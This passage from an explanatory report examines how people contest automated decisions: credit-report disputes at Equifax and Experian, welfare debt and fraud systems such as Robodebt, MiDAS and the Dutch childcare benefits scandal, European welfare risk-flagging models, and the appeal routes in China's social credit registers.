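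The presumption is meant to spare a bureau from investigating the same claim every week, which is reasonable, but it is fair only if the first reinvestigation was sound. The CFPB found that Equifax had no adequate way to check whether a consumer was repeating a dispute because Equifax or the furnisher had got it wrong, and that Equifax knew this.

### When a deleted entry comes back

When a lender tells Equifax to delete a disputed entry, Equifax normally hides the entry and keeps a trace of it, so that it can block the same information if a furnisher reports it again. Sometimes it erased the entry completely, which left nothing to compare with later information. Even when a trace remained, the block worked only if certain fields matched exactly or differed trivially.

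This weakness is serious because lenders sell debts. If the lender sells the supposed $1,200 debt to a collector, the collector will report it under its own name and the deleted entry can return. The FCRA allows a bureau to restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the consumer in writing within five business days. When Equifax's software failed to recognize a returning entry, the company neither obtained the certification nor notified the consumer.

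The woman would then have to start again. Equifax had no dispute code for an entry it had already deleted, so it handled such a complaint as a new dispute and didn't tell the furnisher that the consumer had won before. Staff who wanted the history had to piece it together from several systems.

A dispute could make a file worse. In March 2022, a coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed collection accounts in 46,400 files. The company fixed the code the next month but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. In the process, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

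### What Equifax agreed to change

Most of the changes in the settlement address these failures. Equifax must let online users choose from every dispute code, with an example of each, and tell them which documents it accepts. Result letters must show a disputed account before and after the reinvestigation and explain the codes that Equifax sent to the furnisher. Equifax must also set rules for spotting illogical answers, improve its matching of deleted entries, and review earlier disputes about the same item before it calls a new dispute frivolous.

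The most useful requirement for an auditor is that Equifax must track how often each furnisher gives illogical answers, how often consumers have to dispute its entries again, and how often it confirms disputed entries. A very high confirmation rate might mean that a furnisher has excellent records or that it never checks disputed entries. Many repeat disputes would suggest that it never checks, and reading a sample of files could confirm which explanation is right.

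Equifax also paid a $15 million penalty to the CFPB, but the settlement did not order it to compensate consumers. Equifax had until January 2026 to test the new pages and letters on consumers, and the improved website was due within 120 days of the end of testing, or by about mid-May. The company reports its progress to the CFPB, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed.

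The settlement is due to last until five years after the testing, but the CFPB can end it sooner. In November 2025 the CFPB terminated a separate order against TransUnion, saying the company had met its obligations, and waived any alleged violations of that order. As of June 2026, the CFPB's docket for *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* listed no termination.

### The lawsuit against Experian

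The CFPB sued Experian on January 7, 2025, ten days before the Equifax settlement. Apart from the misleading codes, the CFPB makes two main allegations. One is that Experian accepts furnishers' answers uncritically, even when it holds evidence against them. Consumers often send the case number of a bankruptcy that wiped out the debt, or a document in which the furnisher agreed to delete the entry, and the CFPB says Experian regularly gives this evidence no weight. In some cases, Experian's own file on the consumer allegedly confirmed the bankruptcy.

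The other complaint is about deleted entries that reappear under a new furnisher's name. When it announced the suit, the CFPB said Experian had failed to adopt basic matching tools that would prevent this or make it much rarer.

Experian denies that any of this broke the law. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the company argued that a claim about a faulty reinvestigation requires proof that an entry was actually wrong, and that the CFPB had not identified one after three years of investigation. It also said that the agency had examined its dispute handling for a decade without objecting to the ACDV process, and that courts across the country had accepted the process as reasonable. Experian reads the rule on returning entries as covering only the furnisher that first reported the entry. The FCRA wording the CFPB relies on is "the person who furnishes the information",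 which could be read either way.

The legal points reflect a view that credit bureaus collect what others report, while the lender has the contract and the payment history. Experian quoted a federal appeals court's remark that "credit reporting agencies are not tribunals". Another court had warned of the enormous cost of requiring more detailed checks across the whole credit system. The bureaus also suspect that many disputes are attempts to remove accurately reported debts, often with help from credit repair companies, and they discard letters that seem to come from these companies. The House panel, though critical of the bureaus, accepted that some disputes probably have no merit.

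These arguments are strongest when the question is whether a payment arrived on time, because only the lender is likely to know. They are weaker when the evidence is a court record, the lender's own letter, or something already in the bureau's files. The bureau could then spot a contradiction without deciding who is right, and ask the furnisher to explain it.

A consumer can be right about an error in her credit report and still lose a lawsuit over how the bureau checked it. Experian's lawyers cited a 2018 appeals court decision about a payment that the card company Discover said a customer had missed. The court held that Equifax had investigated reasonably by relying on Discover, although the information turned out to be false. It makes sense for an adviser to send the bureau any evidence that the furnisher is unreliable, since that can weaken this defense.

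Most of the litigation so far has been about whether the CFPB sued too late. In May 2025 the court found some claims too old but let the agency amend its complaint. The two sides then disputed whether a tolling agreement (a contract that pauses the legal time limit) signed by Experian's American parent company also covered the subsidiary that the CFPB was suing. In October, Judge Michelle Williams Court ruled that it did, as Bloomberg Law's *Experian Loses Bid to Shake Old Claims Over Consumer Disputes* (2025) reported. Experian filed its answer in November. As of July 2026, the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page showed the two sides still gathering evidence, and the court had not yet decided whether Experian broke the law.

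The CFPB has continued the case under new leadership. It dropped six other enforcement actions that included FCRA claims, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin.

### How disputes ended from 2019 to 2021

The House panel's figures cover about 336 million disputed items over three years. One dispute often involves several items. Equifax, for example, received around 14 million disputes a year, involving about 36 to 42 million items. The table shows the percentage of items with each outcome.

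| Bureau and outcome | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax: verified as reported | 56.3 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Equifax: updated | 39.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Equifax: deleted | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Experian: verified as reported | 36.7 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Experian: updated only information not in dispute | 11.6 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| Experian: updated | 44.8 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Experian: deleted | 6.9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
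| TransUnion: verified as reported | 47.5 | 47.4 | 50.6 |
| TransUnion: updated | 28.4 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| TransUnion: deleted | 24.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |

The second Experian row belongs with the first, because changing only other details implies that the disputed information stayed the same. With the two rows combined, the bureaus left between 47% and 57% of disputed items unchanged.

An "updated" item is not necessarily a corrected one. Experian told the panel that an update might only add the latest information, such as a recent payment, and Equifax also said that updates happen for several reasons. For example, a consumer might dispute a $2,000 debt that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. If the furnisher confirms the debt as the consumer's and reports that the balance is now $2,150, the bureau would enter the new balance and could count the item as updated, although the consumer's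 file now looks worse.

The table does not show how many updates were corrections. Consumers won on 47% of the items they disputed with Equifax in 2021 if every update corrected an error, and on 5% if none did. The equivalent range is 5% to 52% for Experian and 24% to 49% for TransUnion.

Deletions are ambiguous too, because a bureau must delete any entry it can't verify, even if the entry is accurate. Experian's lawyers, in a summary of the case against the company, included an allegation that it had deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries instead of finishing the reinvestigations within 30 days. The lawyers blamed most such lapses on the pandemic. Some of those entries may have been accurate, and a furnisher could report them again. In 2021, TransUnion deleted about five times as large a share of items as the other two bureaus. Furnishers often report to all three, so it seems unlikely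 that TransUnion's data were five times worse. The gap may have more to do with how each company closed or counted disputes.

The figures are now five years old and leave out disputes that the bureaus discarded without investigation. None of the three companies told the panel that it had paid consumers as a result of a dispute.

### What a dispute cannot change

The FCRA lets people dispute the accuracy or completeness of information in their file. A dispute can correct the recorded features (*x̃* in Freiesleben and colleagues' notation) but can't change the model (*p̂*) or the threshold (*τ*). It would help the loan applicant from the worked example if some of her recorded debt belonged to someone else. But if all the debt were hers, she couldn't use a dispute to argue that losing 10 points for every $1,000 was too harsh or that the pass mark was too high.

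She also could not use a dispute to fix an error in the calculation itself, like the one Equifax made in 2022. The company changed the code on a server that runs scoring models, and the new code calculated some date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax found that the error had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and those of about 139,000 people by 25 or more.

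Equifax did not publicly acknowledge the problem until that August, according to a photo caption in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026). The company agreed to settle the resulting lawsuit but denies wrongdoing, as KIRO 7 reported in *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

The bureaus have also resisted investigating some kinds of data, including hard inquiries, the notes that show a lender looked at someone's file because of a credit application. A hard inquiry can lower a person's score slightly, and an unfamiliar one may be a sign that someone else applied in her name. The CFPB accuses Experian of refusing to reinvestigate disputes about hard inquiries, and the company says the law has never required it to. According to *Equifax $30M Hard Inquiry Dispute Settlement* (Levine, 2026), Equifax has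 agreed to pay $30 million to people who disputed hard inquiries between October 2016 and March 2026. The final approval hearing is set for December 10, 2026.

Winning a dispute doesn't reverse a lender's decision. The consumer can ask the bureau to send the correction to companies that recently received her report, but a lender that refused her has no duty to reconsider. She will usually have to apply again, which adds another hard inquiry. If she loses the dispute, she can add a short statement to her file, but scoring models ignore it.

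In the European Union, someone with a wrong entry in her credit report would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected, usually within one month, though the company can take two more if the request is complex. While the company checks the contested data, she can generally require it to stop using them, whereas an American bureau can keep reporting a disputed entry. If the company refuses to correct the entry, she can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can order a correction. She may not be able to demand a different score this way, because a score is a prediction and can be a poor one without being factually inaccurate. But if a lender relies heavily on the score, the SCHUFA ruling applies, and she can also ask for human review and contest the result. This lets her challenge the score itself, which an American dispute does not,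 though its value depends on what the reviewer is able and willing to change.

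## Appealing a welfare decision that an algorithm made or prompted

A credit dispute can change what is in someone's file but not what a lender decided. Welfare claimants have a stronger right on paper, because they can usually appeal the decision itself, first within the agency and then to a tribunal or a judge. What an appeal can achieve depends on the software's role in the decision.

Some systems make the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debts, and Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, issued findings of fraud. In both cases the claimant owed money immediately and could appeal. Other systems only flag claimants for investigation, and a flagged claimant has nothing to appeal until the investigation ends in a cut or a debt. Even then, the tribunal will consider whether she broke the rules, but normally not why the agency chose to investigate her.

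The right to appeal directly did not stop Robodebt, though. Claimants won appeals for years while the department kept using the method they had successfully challenged.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on their earnings each fortnight. Claimants reported these earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services, which compared the reports with annual pay figures from the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), by Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the process. The comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff used to investigate the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious, with legal powers to get records from employers. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. It saved labor partly by no longer asking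 employers for records. Claimants instead had to explain discrepancies online, and the software filled any gaps they left by dividing the annual pay evenly over the period of employment.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 a fortnight before the payment falls, and then loses 50 cents for every extra dollar. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman who works casual shifts for one employer earns $20,800 in a year, an average of $800 a fortnight. She claims the benefit for only ten fortnights, when shifts are scarce, and reports all her earnings.

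| Fortnights | Actual pay in each | Correct benefit | Benefit if she had earned $800 | Alleged overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with no shifts | $0 | $500 | $150 | 6 × $350 = $2,100 |
| 4 with a few shifts | $300 | $400 | $150 | 4 × $250 = $1,000 |
| 16 busy ones, no claim | $1,225 | none | none | none |

The software would find that she owed $3,100, and the department could add a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the total to $3,410. Yet she had received exactly what she was entitled to, and the tax office's figure was correct. The false debt arose because the software counted pay from busy fortnights, when she claimed nothing, as income in the fortnights when she needed help.

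Averaging could also favor a claimant. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next should lose $50 of benefit, but if her income were averaged to $100 in each, she would lose nothing. Glenn found errors in both directions, and the department had not modeled how common either was. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, the department's own pilot had already implied that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

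To clear herself, the woman would have to show what she earned in each fortnight, perhaps five or six years earlier. The tax office asks people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips. Centrelink staff told her that she was responsible for contacting the employer, and debt collectors pursued her for $5,874.53, which the department eventually reduced to zero. Mr S, a security guard with irregular shifts, had accepted the annual figure online because it was correct, and accepting it triggered the averaging. His $3,777.43 debt was also reduced to zero.

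Even payslips may not settle a dispute over a debt. Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* describes a man whose weekly payslips gave his total hours and pay but not the days he had worked, so they could not show which benefit fortnight the money belonged to. He had also reported his pay after tax instead of before it, so the debt was not simply false. The dispute reached the High Court of Australia in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

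Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. That would be a fair defense if the department had been entitled to average when a payslip was missing, but its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found that officials had concealed this advice from the Ombudsman's office. Glenn's case studies are therefore more reliable than his conclusion.

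### What happened to claimants who won

The most complete record of a single Robodebt comes from the court case of Deanna Amato, who had received a student benefit in 2012 while working at a café. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the department wrote to an address she had left about three years earlier, and kept writing there after one letter came back marked "return to sender". In March 2018 it sent a demand to that address for $3,215.38, including a penalty for not replying. Even without the penalty, the debt was more than the $2,882.20 it had paid her. She found out about the debt in January 2019, after the department had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87.

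Her complaint led to a "quality compliance check". An officer noticed that the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit and removed it, but left the averaging in place. The new demand was for $2,754.82. Ms D, another of Glenn's complainants, asked for a reassessment online one evening and got a text message at 2 a.m. saying the decision stood. She took her payslips to a service center and asked again, and a specialist cut her debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21. Internal review could correct a debt for someone who persisted and had the documents, but reviewers did not question the averaging method.

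The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. At its first tier, a tribunal member heard the claimant in private, normally without the department there, which made an appeal manageable without a lawyer. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so later claimants could not look up the arguments that had succeeded.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, required the department to answer questions about the legal basis for a debt. The department declined to attend and sent written submissions that did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an averaged income could not prove an overpayment, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. In September he learned that the government was not renewing his appointment, as The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary*.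 The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that the government did this to prevent scrutiny.

In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney counts 220 first-tier rulings that invalidated Robodebts. The Royal Commission used a wider measure, counting 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 in which they accepted averaging. These figures appear in Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal. The department took none of the adverse rulings to the second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

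First-tier decisions did not bind the department in other cases, and the members disagreed, so it had some excuse for not following every ruling. But the second tier existed to settle such disagreements. Carney told the commission that the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, according to InDaily's *Legal foundation completely missing* (2023). Its own lawyers repeatedly concluded that the adverse rulings contained no legal error that it could appeal. In May 2018, one recommendation against appealing gave another reason, that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

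The rulings did not circulate well inside the department either. A former head of its appeals branch testified that she had not read the key decision. She said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). That is reasonable, but a clerk could have counted the rulings that rejected averaging.

Claimants needed a court to get a public answer on whether the debts were lawful. Madeleine Masterton filed a Federal Court case in February 2019. In May, as the case was coming up for hearing, the department wiped her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. The department did much the same to Amato in August. It used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank, found an overpayment of $1.48, waived it and returned her refund. It had actually underpaid her by about $485. But Amato also claimed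 interest on the money the department had held, and the court could not rule on interest without deciding whether taking the money had been lawful. In November 2019 the government conceded that it could not defend the debt. The next morning it abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts, according to Carney (2020).

Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can rule on recurring issues, and other members must take its guidance into account. Kyrou thought these powers would have forced the government to confront the Robodebt problem by March 2017, but acknowledged that an agency could avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle.

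### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also made findings of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the software decide that a claimant had committed fraud and impose the penalty, which was four times the alleged overpayment. On an alleged overpayment of $1,000, the claimant would owe $5,000 in all. The state could then collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

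The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency often made a mistake very similar to Robodebt's. Employers report wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefit depends on the week, and the agency averaged the quarterly wages across the weeks. Suppose a man claims benefit for eight weeks, then finds work and earns $6,500 in the last five weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he seems to have worked throughout his claim and hidden it. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, among cases in which staff had played some part, 72% of those reversed involved averaged wages. The *Detroit Free Press* also obtained records of a data-import fault that meant the system often accused people without the information it needed, as Government Technology reported in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated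 System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

Many people learned they had been accused of fraud too late to appeal. The agency sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which people who had gone back to work had little reason to check. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat the silence as grounds for a fraud finding, which the claimant then had 30 days to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people adequate notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time.

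Claimants who reached a hearing usually won. The auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. Michigan Public (2015) reported that one claimant, Patterson, paid a lawyer $2,000 he had put aside for taxes, and that the judge found no evidence of fraud.

In most systems, nobody can know whether people who don't appeal would have won. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, however, reports that it later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases that had not been appealed, nearly 13 times the 4,955 that had been settled on appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the reviewed cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts all the reversals at about 44,000, which implies that the agency reversed roughly 44% of the cases its staff had handled. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier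 review of only some of the computer-only cases.

A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Some people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake. Even so, people who did not appeal a computer-only finding had nearly as good a case as those who did. Staff involvement roughly halved the share of bad findings, but the remaining share would still be unacceptable in court.

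### Dutch childcare benefits and the rule the courts upheld

Robodebt claimants in Australia won their appeals, but the department ignored the rulings. In the Netherlands, parents who went to court lost because the judges agreed with the agency.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance toward childcare and checked afterward whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority also selected parents in other ways, such as investigating everyone who used a suspect childcare agency. Around 11,000 parents faced extra checks because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

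The risk model helped decide which families the tax authority scrutinized, but an ordinary legal rule determined how much they owed. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 in a year, of which the allowance covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could show they had paid only €1,500 of their share, a proportionate rule would recognize €11,500 of the €12,000 and take back about €417. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, they were entitled to nothing and had to repay the full €10,000. The authority demanded such sums immediately, in a single payment, and cut parents off from future benefits, according to NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme child benefits scandal victims will fail* (2021).

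An appeal is little use against a rule like that. The parents in the example would lose even if they proved that they were honest, that €500 was missing because of a clerical error, and that repayment would ruin them. Parents could win only if they had the papers to show that there was no real gap in their records.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, read the legislation as requiring the authority to grant either the full allowance or nothing. Officials could then defend their decisions by citing the court, which could in turn cite the law parliament had passed. In October 2019 the judges changed their reading to allow proportionate decisions without waiting for parliament to change the law, so it is hard to argue that the law had forced the old reading on them. Two years later the head of the court's administrative law division apologized for keeping to the strict line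 too long and said, "We should have offered these parents better legal protection", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, criticized ministers, parliament and the courts. A second inquiry concluded in 2024 that the Council of State had continued to approve the approach after its disastrous consequences were known. It recommended wider access to legal aid, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

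### Challenging a flag

Parents in the Dutch scandal could at least contest a debt, but a claimant whom software has only picked for investigation can't tell on her own whether it treats her group unfairly. She would need to know whom it picked, whom it left alone, and what the investigators found. Most of the evidence about European flagging systems comes from journalists and campaign groups who obtained data that no claimant could have got for an appeal.

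Rotterdam gave reporters the fullest access. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the city's model and training data, so they could rebuild the system and test how a person's characteristics affected their score. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations and used it to score about 30,000 welfare recipients. WIRED reported that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city had stopped using it by then. According to WIRED, external auditors had warned in 2021 that people could not find out whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. The reporters also traced people it had flagged, including Imane, a mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly.

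The Swedish evidence covers less of the system but includes a random sample, which the Rotterdam data lacked. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to score parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The data cover 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017, of whom 5,082 were picked by the model and 1,047 at random, according to Lighthouse Reports. The random cases show how common mistakes were in each group of applicants. If women and men made mistakes equally often in the random sample, but the model flagged many more women who had made none, then the difference came from the model and not from the applicants' conduct. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the model discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education.

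The reporters got these data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency, after the agency had refused to release them. According to Amnesty International, a flag could lead to a standard check, which allows for honest mistakes, or to one by a "control" department for suspected crime. Sweden's data protection authority stepped in from June 2025, and the agency has since stopped using the model, as Computer Weekly reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The reporters' figures cover one benefit in one year, so they do not show how the agency's other models behaved.

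In France, campaigners are trying to challenge a welfare risk score that gives people nothing to appeal. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, scores each household to help its local offices choose whom to check. In 2024, 15 organizations asked the fund to abolish the scoring. It did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal, so they challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The filing by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, shows that they are contesting the decision to run the system at all, so they don't need to identify anyone it flagged.

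CNAF describes its model as a statistical aid and says that a person carries out the check. But in minutes from November 2025, CNAF (2025) recorded a warning from its ethics advisers that a score could legally count as an automated decision if it proved decisive, even with a person involved. The CJEU took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA ruling.

The fund replaced its model in January 2026 and published the new source code, which it had earlier refused to do. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognized the scoring's discriminatory effects. The campaigners then asked for the older model's code as well, because that model was in use when the fund refused to abolish the system. They expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. The new code helps outsiders examine future scores, but a household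 that was checked in 2023 can't use it to find out why.

In France, correcting an income figure can make a welfare claimant more likely to be investigated. Income declarations now arrive already filled in with data from employers, and claimants can change a wrong figure. According to the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, a household that lowered the figure by at least €150 in two or more quarterly declarations was 2.9 times as likely to end up in the group that CNAF targets (CNAF (2025)). The committee heard that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken, which explains why they predict errors. But a claimant whose employer really did report too much has no other way to get the right benefit.

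Denmark's system is harder to assess from outside. WIRED reported that the country's welfare authority increased the number of state databases it could use from three to nine and developed machine-learning models to predict who might be cheating. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) warned of discrimination from models that look for unusual household patterns and foreign ties. It based this warning on how the models work, without the error rates that the Swedish reporters could measure. *Denmark’s AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination* (Hoosen, 2024) reports that the Danish authority denied the accusation, saying that its work had a legal basis and was not social scoring.

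### Proof, payment and help

On paper the agency usually has to prove a debt. What matters is who loses when nobody has the evidence.

| System | Who lost if records were missing | Money during the dispute | Where claimants found help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The claimant, although the law required the department to establish a debt | Debt collectors could keep calling during a reassessment | Legal aid, community legal centers, the Ombudsman |
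| MiDAS | The claimant, if she missed the questionnaire; at a hearing, usually the agency | The state could take wages and tax refunds after a fraud finding | Paid lawyers and an advocacy project |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The parent, for the whole year's allowance | Immediate repayment, often with further benefits stopped | Lawyers, if the parent could get one |
| Flagging systems | Depends on the investigation; the flag itself isn't in dispute | Depends on national law and the benefit | Journalists and campaign groups, for the system as a whole |

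Robodebt's rules of evidence gave averaged tax data more weight than the earnings claimants had reported. By the time of Amato's debt, officers had to complete each case by following detailed instructions. Under these, they were not to rely on the fortnightly earnings a claimant had reported at the time unless the department had already verified them. Averaged tax data could be suitable evidence, even though no one had checked it against any fortnight. The department already held the claimant's account of the relevant period but used a figure for a different period instead.

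The timing of an appeal can matter as much as the proof. American welfare recipients get their *Goldberg v. Kelly* hearing before payments stop, so that an eligible person isn't left destitute while she waits. A demand for an old overpayment concerns money she has already spent, so the same reasoning does not automatically protect her from collection. Under Robodebt, people still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before deductions began. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms B, had obtained extra time and a reassessment, but debt collectors contacted her anyway. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency neither start nor continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. It also recommended bringing back a six-year limit on recovering old debts.

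If agencies paused collection during appeals, some people who do owe money would appeal just to delay paying. An agency can address this by deciding appeals quickly. The harm from continuing to collect is harder to repair, because a person with no savings may give up a good case to keep her rent money.

Legal help was decisive in challenges to the whole method. First-tier hearings in Australia were informal enough for a person to win without a lawyer, but a lawyer came up with Amato's claim for interest. The commission asked the government to take legal aid's work on Robodebt into account when it next considered funding. People challenging flagging systems need help even earlier, because someone must obtain the data before anyone can know there is a case.

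### When an appeal exists only on paper

An auditor examining how an agency responds to losing appeals should ask for every ruling against it in the past two years, sorted by the reason the claimant won, and for the change the agency made in response to each common reason. If claimants keep winning on the same point and the agency neither appeals nor changes its practice, the appeals are correcting individual bills but not the billing method. The auditor should also ask for debts the agency cancelled shortly before a hearing, because the figures for lost cases leave them out.

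The review files will show whether reviewers could change anything that mattered. An internal reviewer who has to apply the same formula and the same rules of evidence will find typing errors and confirm the rest. It is useful to check, in cases that a tribunal later overturned, whether the internal reviewer had the deciding evidence or could have obtained it with powers the agency chose not to use. Courts can be just as constrained. If judges say in every case that the law leaves no room for the claimant's circumstances, a high rate of upheld decisions mostly reflects how harsh the rule is.

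Any check of appeal deadlines should include whether the notice reached the claimant. Returned letters, unopened online messages and unanswered calls should not start the time limit, and an agency that can't say how many of its notices reached anyone doesn't know whether its claimants had a chance to appeal. It is a bad sign if a claimant's silence alone is enough to establish a debt, and worse if it also leads to a penalty. Collection records will show whether money was taken before the appeal deadline had passed.

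When a system flags people for investigation, the auditor can ask the agency how someone who suspects she was unfairly selected could find out, and who could stop her from being selected again. If people can appeal only against the outcome of an investigation, someone who has been investigated and cleared three times has nothing to appeal. The auditor should also check whether asking for a correction is one of the system's inputs.

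## Objecting to a record and having it lifted in China's social credit system

A welfare agency that flags a claimant usually keeps the flag to itself, whereas Chinese courts and agencies publish many of their negative records so that other people will act on them. In August 2026, courts in Jiangxi province released the names of 132 people who had not complied with a judgment. Ifeng's *132 People Exposed at Once* (2026) published the names and invited readers to check whether they knew anyone on the list and to press them to pay. People on such a list can usually find out why they are there. Getting removed is harder, and the process depends on whether the record is false or true.

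### The registers and who fills them

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, oversees Credit China, the main public register, and decides jointly with the central bank what may go into a credit record. According to their notes on the *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025), the catalogue has 13 categories, from business registration to court judgments, and agencies may add anything else only if a law or central policy allows it. Their notes on the companion *National Basic List of Penalties for Untrustworthiness* (2025) describe 14 penalties, including bans from an industry and limits on spending, foreign travel and school admission. New editions in spring 2026 kept both totals, GMT8 Press reported in *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

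Ministries also keep blacklists for their own sectors. The financial regulator's rules for a new blacklist took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Webull's notice of the regulations. Agencies rate companies separately on matters such as tax and customs, often by points, but companies have no overall score, according to the law firm CMS (2026). In spring 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to combine these ratings gradually.

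In most of these systems a person makes the decision and software spreads it.

| Record | Who decides on the entry | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on Credit China | Officials at the agency that imposed the penalty | Displays the record and shares it with other agencies |
| Sector blacklists | Officials applying the ministry's conditions | Passes names to agencies and companies that enforce the limits |
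| Company ratings | Officials choose the indicators | Often adds up points and assigns a grade |
| Judgment defaulter list | A court, with its president's signature | Publishes the name, and booking systems refuse tickets |
| Rongcheng's points | Departments and village record keepers report what people did | Adds or deducts points and assigns a grade |
| Central bank's credit register | Lenders report loans and repayments | Compiles credit reports for lenders |

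The credit register has its own legislation and objection procedure, and the public cannot browse it. Courts notify credit reporting agencies of judgment defaulters, so defaulters can find the listing in their credit files too.

### Points and grades in Rongcheng

Rongcheng's points system is the closest thing to the citizen score that many foreigners imagine. Every resident started with 1,000 points, which put them in grade A.

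| Grade | Points |
|---|---|
| AAA | 1,050 or more |
| AA | 1,030 to 1,049 |
| A | 960 to 1,029 |
| B | 850 to 959 |
| C | 600 to 849 |
| D | Below 600 |

Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that residents lost 5 points for a traffic ticket, gained 30 for a city-level award and fell straight to a C grade for drunk driving. At those rates, someone with an A would rise to AAA with two awards or fall to B with nine tickets. People in the top grade could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating and could borrow on better terms.

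A resident who disagreed with a deduction could take it to the city's credit office, which had to check with whoever had reported the event. The total was simple addition that she could check herself, so any real dispute would be over whether the event happened and whether the official had filed it under the right heading. An objection could not change the table of point values. No published figures show how many residents objected or got points back.

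Rongcheng made participation voluntary for individuals in 2021, and central policy has since moved the same way. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on the whole system, which the American law professor Larry Backer (2025) reproduced with a commentary in *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. Under the opinions, local governments may rate individuals only as a guide to giving rewards, and may not use private or non-credit information in those ratings. On that reading, a city could still deny a low-scoring resident the heating discount but could not fine her for her score.

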